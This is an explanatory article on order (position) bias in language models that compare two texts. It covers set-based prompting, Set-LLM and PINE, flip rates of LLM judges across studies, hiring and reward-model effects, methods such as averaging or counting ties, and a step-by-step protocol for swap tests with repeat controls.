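Set-based prompting keeps both texts in one prompt but removes the information about which came first. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the position numbers and the attention mask, the two parts of a model that carry this information. The model's trained weights stay the same.

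In a prompt made up of "Same?", the two shortened pizza texts and "Answer", set-based prompting starts numbering both texts at the same position. The numbering then continues with "Answer" after the end of the longer text.

| Token | Same? | six | pepperoni | pizzas | six | pizzas | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Set-based position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

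Putting "six pizzas" first doesn't change any word's set-based position. The new mask also blocks attention between the two texts, so the "pizzas" in "six pizzas" can attend only to "Same?", "six" and itself, whichever text comes first. "Answer" can attend to everything before it.

The proof follows from the weighted sum that attention computes for each token. Each term depends on a token's content and position, and the mask determines which terms are included. Switching the texts changes only the order in which the terms are added, which does not affect the sum. Each layer therefore passes the same vectors to the next, and the final probabilities are identical. The difference d, defined earlier, is exactly zero for every pair.

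Any label that shows the order breaks this guarantee. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to remove the letters or numbers from the options when they tested multiple-choice questions. When they put the numbers back, accuracy improved, but the model could tell the original order again. The "Sentence 1:" and "Sentence 2:" labels in the ChatGPT paraphrase prompt would also break the guarantee. Such labels are easy to remove in an order-invariant task, but a judge model is harder to adapt because it needs a way to name the winner other than "A" or "B".

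The effect on accuracy varied between models. McIlroy-Young and colleagues asked eight models the questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with the options in their normal order and then reversed. They calculated the share of questions that each model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. With set-based prompting, accuracy was between these two figures for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. This test is lenient because the two figures are far apart for a model that often changes its answer when the options are reversed, so its accuracy could drop noticeably and still be between them.

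The MMLU test of set-based prompting was stricter, because it included all 24 orders of the four options for some of the models. With set-based prompting, the Llama 2 models did about as well as or better than they did with the options in a typical order, but Llama 3 did only as well as it did with its worst order.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses: the model does less computation, it can no longer use one text to interpret the words in the other, and it never encountered this arrangement of positions in training. Further training could fix the third problem. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained a model on set-based prompts and report significantly better accuracy on MMLU and on two other multiple-choice tests that were not part of the training.

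On part of MMLU, changing only the causal mask reduced the difference between the normal and reversed orders much more than changing only the positions did, although the effect varied between models. This suggests that the mask contributes more to order effects than position encoding does in these models.

### Two later designs

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) makes a larger change. It uses the same kind of shared positions and also blocks attention between the texts, but it removes the causal mask from the whole prompt. Words within each text can therefore attend to later words as well as earlier ones, and the question can attend to both texts.

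Egressy and Stühmer explain why sharing positions isn't enough without also blocking attention between statements. For example, one person may find Paris great and London awful, while another thinks the opposite. If each person's two statements have the same form and share positions, "great" and "awful" have the same position number. If every word can also attend to every other, the model receives the same collection of words and positions from both people, so it can't match each opinion to its city. Blocking attention between the statements ensures that each opinion is processed only with its own city.

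A model needs further training before it can work this way. Egressy and Stühmer trained five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets, which took one to four hours for each combination of model and dataset. They report that Set-LLM matched or beat the original models when the options came in random order. It beat them by far more when the worst order was chosen for each question, as expected, because its output doesn't depend on the order.

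The guarantee is mathematically exact, but it holds only approximately on a computer because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. These differences can grow over many layers and could change the decision on a pair whose score is very close to the threshold. To limit this, Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher numerical precision, which makes them slower. Rounding should affect set-based prompting in the same way.

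*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that lets each of the two texts draw on the other. A word can use only the earlier words in its own text, but it can use every word of the other text. PINE encodes positions as if the text being processed came last, so it processes x as if x followed y, and y as if y followed x. Both texts therefore get the advantage that only the second text has in an ordinary prompt.

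PINE uses the content of the two texts to choose their order for the words that come after them. For each of these words, it measures how strongly the word attends to each text before position encoding is applied, then places the text with the stronger attention closer to the word. These strengths don't depend on the original order, so the result doesn't either. The proof requires this change in every layer and every attention head. PINE needs no further training, but measuring attention and sorting the texts takes extra time.

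Wang and colleagues report that PINE improved accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points when models judged pairs of answers to reasoning problems from RewardBench. With PINE, Llama-3-70B did better than the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The gain is surprisingly large, because a judge that flips on a pair is already right in one of the two orders. Correcting every flip would therefore raise its average accuracy by only half its flip rate. Unless the original judges flipped on at least 16% to 20% of the pairs, PINE must also have corrected some verdicts that were wrong in both orders. Attention between the two answers could have helped with that. An earlier method that blocked attention between texts, as set-based prompting does, performed poorly in the paper's text-generation tests.

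Set-based prompting, Set-LLM and PINE all require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't use them. They have been tested on multiple-choice questions, judge models, document search and similar tasks, but not on paraphrases or word senses. They are most useful with long lists, because running every order takes a lot of computation when even four options have 24 orders. Two texts have only two orders, and averaging the results of both runs removes the effect of order without changing the model.

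## Using a model to compare two texts

Suppose that two equally good chatbots answer the same 1,000 questions, and a judge model compares each pair of answers. On 750 pairs, the judge picks the same answer in either order, and each chatbot wins 375 of them. On the other 250, it picks whichever answer comes first. If one chatbot's answers always come first, that chatbot wins 375 + 250 = 625 pairs, or 62.5%. This would look like a clear victory, since chance alone would rarely move the result more than about 3 points from 50%.

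Now suppose the judge compares every pair in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie. Each chatbot then has 375 wins and 250 ties. If a tie is worth half a point, both score 50%.

Adding more questions would not correct the result from testing only one order. With 10,000 pairs, the chatbot in the first position would still win 62.5% of them, and the smaller margin of error would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

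Results from a single order can also look coherent even when the order affects them. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models compare the answer options of 1,140 exam questions two at a time, in both orders. GPT-4o preferred the same option in both orders on only 67.1% of pairs, and the other four models did so on 73% to 83%. Yet within one order, a model that preferred option a to b and b to c usually preferred a to c as well. The models scored 89 to 97 out of 100 for this kind of consistency, compared with 59 for random choices.

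### Choosing the sounder research design

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran a large swap test on recent models. They took experiments from published machine learning papers and had a model describe each as a research proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. A model then wrote a second version with one deliberate flaw, such as letting a method use data that should be reserved for the final test. The change usually affected about 2% of the text. Other models had to choose the sounder design in each of 1,858 such pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

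Exactly one design in each pair is supposed to be right, so a model that judges a pair correctly in only one order has changed its choice, or flipped. The table gives each model's flip rate, calculated from the number of such pairs. The last column comes from a check on those pairs that is described below.

| Model | Flip rate | Identified the planted flaw when right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 86.4% |
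| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.8% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 88.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21.5% | 89.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 22.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.1% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.5% | 82.4% |
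| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 89.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the lowest flip rates on JudgeBench (2.2%) but the highest here, so order may rarely change a judge's decisions on one task and often change them on another. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. Its average accuracy over the two orders implies a flip rate of roughly 16% to 20%.

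These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary selection of proposals. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders, which left the harder ones. They also estimate, from a human review of 210 pairs, that 14% of the benchmark has no clear flaw or no clear winner. Claude Opus 4.6 itself inserted the flaws, though it is unclear whether this affected its choices.

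Each model answered only once in each order, so some flips may be noise. But noise would favour neither position. When most models were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original design first, which means they picked the first design both times. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how a model judges the original.

Another check tested whether the right answers on flipped pairs were lucky guesses. Claude Opus 4.7 received a description of the planted flaw and each model's reasoning from the order in which that model was right. It judged whether the reasoning named the changed detail and correctly explained why the change was harmful. The reasoning did both in 85.5% of 8,781 cases. In nearly all the others, it named the right detail but gave a different reason.

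The models usually noticed the real flaw in one order but still chose the flawed design in the other. In one example, a model wrote that leaving failed cases out of a win rate "raises a red flag" when the original came first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study when the original came second.

The check doesn't prove that noticing the flaw caused the right choice. The two designs differed so little that a model leaning towards the first one would have had few other differences to cite in support of it. A flipped pair can still be useful, because a person who reads both explanations would often find the decisive argument in one of them.

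Order can affect a model even when its decision stays the same. Several models, especially the Claude Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second, on pairs that they got right in both orders.

### Hiring decisions and training data

When a model compares two CVs, their order can affect its choice more than the gender of the applicants' names. Rozado (2026, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name. Across about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the candidate listed first in 63.5% and the one with the female name in 56.9%. Twenty-one of the models significantly favoured the first candidate, while gemini-2.0-flash-thinking favoured the second.

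The candidates had ordinary names, so this wasn't a preference for the letter A. Rozado tested that preference separately by calling the candidates A and B, and A won only 52.3% of the time.

Rozado ran each pair twice to swap the names, not to compare the two orders of the CVs, and so reports no flip rate. If the CVs were ordered at random, the formula for position bias gives a minimum flip rate of 27% for a first-position share of 63.5%, averaged over the models. That is close to the 250 pairs in 1,000 from the opening example.

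The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, which makes position more likely to affect the choice, but employers also tend to compare similar candidates at the end of a search. The direction of the bias may depend on how strong the candidates are. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of hiring and colour choices, found that models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were weak. It also found that position effects were mostly larger than gender effects.

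Position bias can also enter a chatbot's training, because developers often train chatbots on another model's comparisons of answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries. The largest model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the smallest chose the second 99% of the time. Across both orders, the smallest model therefore chose the second summary about 77% of the time.

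Testing in only one order can misrepresent the accuracy of a model that compares two texts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a model for scoring answers during training, scored 75.8% on one benchmark in one order and 29.6% in the other. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The better answer was probably in the same position in most of that benchmark's pairs.

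Training can also reduce a model's average preference for one position without reliably removing it. The reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) at first favoured the second of two texts. During reinforcement learning, the average share of comparisons in which it chose the second text moved towards 50%, but the share still varied between batches of training examples until the developers added a correction for position.

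No flip rates seem to be available for order-invariant uses such as removing duplicate records. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) gives a typical prompt, which lists "Record 1" and "Record 2" and asks whether they refer to the same real-world entity. The nearest measured figures are for paraphrases, such as ChatGPT's 13%, but they come from a different task and an old model.

### Four ways to handle order

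Someone who can't retrain or rebuild the model can still limit the effect of order in several ways. The table compares four of them for a single pair of texts.

| Method | Removes | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | Any systematic advantage for one side | Flips, as random errors | One call |
| Both orders, disagreements as ties | The advantage of either position | Undecided pairs | Two calls |
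| Both orders, average log-odds | The effect of order on the decision | Answers that are wrong on average | Two calls and access to probabilities |
| Each text scored alone | The order of the two texts | Equal scores and effects of the scoring guide | Two calls, often with lower accuracy |

**Random order** works well when only the total over many pairs matters. In the opening example, each chatbot would win about 125 of the 250 pairs that position decides, and the final score would usually be within 1.6 points of 50%. Position would still decide each of those 250 pairs, which may be acceptable when ranking chatbots but not when comparing job applicants, because an applicant could lose only because their CV came second.

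**Counting disagreements as ties** gives the same average score as random order, but it also shows which pairs' verdicts depend on the order. Suppose the better chatbot wins 450 of the 750 stable pairs. It would win 70% of all pairs if it always came first, but only 45% if it always came second, which would make it look worse than its rival. Random order and the tie rule both give about 57.5%. Leaving out the ties gives 60%, which describes only the pairs where the judge picked the same chatbot in both orders.

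The tie rule, which gives half credit when a model's choice changes with the order of the texts, has been common in AI-labelled preference data since at least 2023, when *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* described it. It is more lenient than the main score in *Tampered ML*, which counts such a pair as an error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% with half credit for these pairs and 43% with none, so researchers should state which rule they use.

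**Averaging** the results from both orders can also decide pairs where the judge's choice flips. If a judge gives text A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85. Their average is 0.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66, so A wins. If the judge gives numerical scores, one can average those instead, without access to probabilities. *HRLAIF* (2024) compares two responses in both orders and ranks them by average score.

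When a task needs a yes or no, averaging the model's scores for the two orders or asking a person is more useful than calling the result a tie. For example, a database program can't use a tie to choose between merging two records and keeping them separate.

Scoring each text alone rules out flips caused by order and takes fewer calls for a large group. Scoring ten texts takes ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

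The drawback of scoring texts separately is that the model can't check one against the other. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, three times, and chose the design with the higher average. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate than when it compared the designs directly. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, which makes sense because it had the most to gain from removing the effect of order. Whitehouse and colleagues' judges lost almost no accuracy when they scored texts separately, but they were trained to do so, and the texts in each pair differed by more than a single small edit.

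Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, even though the same judges often picked a clear winner when comparing the answers directly. Those choices may reflect small real differences that the scores were too coarse to record, or preferences with no good basis.

Besides being sensitive to order, direct comparison is more easily swayed than separate scoring by features that judges like but that don't make an answer better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that adding such features reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% with separate scores. Separate scoring is therefore safer when writers may be trying to please the judge, though direct comparison is better at finding subtle differences.

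Even when a model scores each text separately, its scores can depend on order if the prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged such lists so that each score appeared equally often in each of five places. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in last place 31.4% of the time and the score in first place 11.5%, while an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. Across the models they tested, changing the order of the list changed which text ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Using a few random orders of the list removed most of the problem.

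### Whether averaging only hides errors

Kumar and Joshi object that averaging the two outputs hides a model's errors without correcting them. They are right that averaging doesn't improve the model, since the average is still wrong when the model is wrong in both orders.

But averaging has a different aim. It gives one decision per pair, whichever text the user enters first, because the average of two numbers doesn't depend on which comes first. Two customers who submit the same pair in opposite orders should get the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. (Sampling noise can still separate them, unless the system stores the result.)

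Averaging also improves accuracy if it picks the right answer on more than half of the flipped pairs. Suppose a model is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and flips on 20%. With a single random order, it is right 70% of the time. On each flipped pair, averaging picks the answer with the larger log-odds. If that answer is right in 60% of flips, accuracy rises to 72%, and if it is right in only 40%, accuracy falls to 68%.

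Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged scores over different orders of the scoring list. They compared this with averaging the same number of scores from one fixed order, so that both methods reduced random noise. Averaging over different orders brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly for strongly biased models. In the other four, the difference was too small to be sure of. Averaging over orders reliably removes the dependence on order, but it may not improve accuracy.

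Reporting only decisions averaged over both sentence orders can hide a model's inconsistency. An average of 0.5 can come from a probability of 0.5 in each order or from 0.95 in one and 0.05 in the other, and the model contradicts itself only in the second case. Publishing the flip rate, which measures how often switching the order changes the decision, alongside the averaged decisions makes these contradictions visible.

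### Why a swap test needs a repeat control

A swap test needs a repeat control even if the tester fixes the model version and sets the temperature to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used these settings to run four judges ten times on identical prompts, with the answers in the same order. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the two benchmarks that use direct comparisons.

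| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

If a swap test on AlpacaEval found a flip rate of 10%, order would cause almost all of the flips for Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost none for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester can't use another judge's repeat rate (how often it changes its decision when the order stays the same), since these rates differ by a factor of about 40.

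Ayyagari suspects that the changes come from tiny rounding differences on shared servers, but couldn't check this from outside. The true rates of change may be higher, because the provider may sometimes have returned a stored answer to a repeated prompt. In a swap test, stored answers would make the order effect look larger than it is, because they hide changes between repeats of the same prompt, while the switched prompt is new and gets a fresh answer.

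Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once across repeated runs on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Two runs per pair are enough to estimate how often verdicts repeat on average, but they will miss most of the unstable pairs. A single important decision calls for taking a majority vote over more runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that, at the default temperature, the majority of 11 votes matches the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. Dividing the votes evenly between the two orders would also balance out the effect of position.

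Ayyagari also tried switching the order of the answers on 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's repeat rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same chatbot won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for that pair of chatbots, but the evidence is weaker than that. A judge with a strong position bias can still repeat its verdicts consistently, as Qwen 3 8B did, and the unchanged winner shows only that any bias was too small to reverse the overall result. Comparing individual verdicts between the two orders would have given the flip rate.

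### Testing one's own task

A test of a few hundred pairs is enough to decide whether order matters for a particular use.

1. **Choose the pairs.** Take about 400 at random from the real task, including the difficult ones. If 13% of them flip, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 17%. With 100 pairs it would be 8% to 21%, and with 1,000 it would be 11% to 15%.
2. **Run each pair four times, twice in each order.** This takes 1,600 calls for 400 pairs. Keep the model version, settings, wording and answer options the same, and turn off stored answers if the provider allows it. Mix the two orders together so that a change on the provider's servers doesn't affect only one of them.
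3. **Calculate the flip rate and the repeat rate.** For the flip rate, compare each run in one order with each run in the other, and average the results. For the repeat rate, compare the two runs within each order. The flip rate minus the repeat rate estimates how much of the inconsistency comes from order.
4. **Count the direction of the flips.** In a preference task, count how often the model chose the first position in both orders and how often it chose the second. A split of 36 to 16 is unlikely to be chance, since the difference of 20 is 2.8 times the square root of the 52 flips. In a yes/no task, count changes from yes to no and from no to yes separately.
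5. **Check accuracy where correct answers are available.** Report the shares of pairs that the model got right in both orders, in one order and in neither.

The tester should report the number of pairs, how they chose the pairs and handled ties, the model and its settings, and the full prompt. The results should include the flip rate with its confidence interval, the repeat rate, and the direction of the flips. If the flip rate is no higher than the repeat rate, running each pair once in a random order is probably enough. If it is clearly higher, a random order may still be enough for an overall ranking, but individual decisions require running the pair in both orders. The tester should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes.
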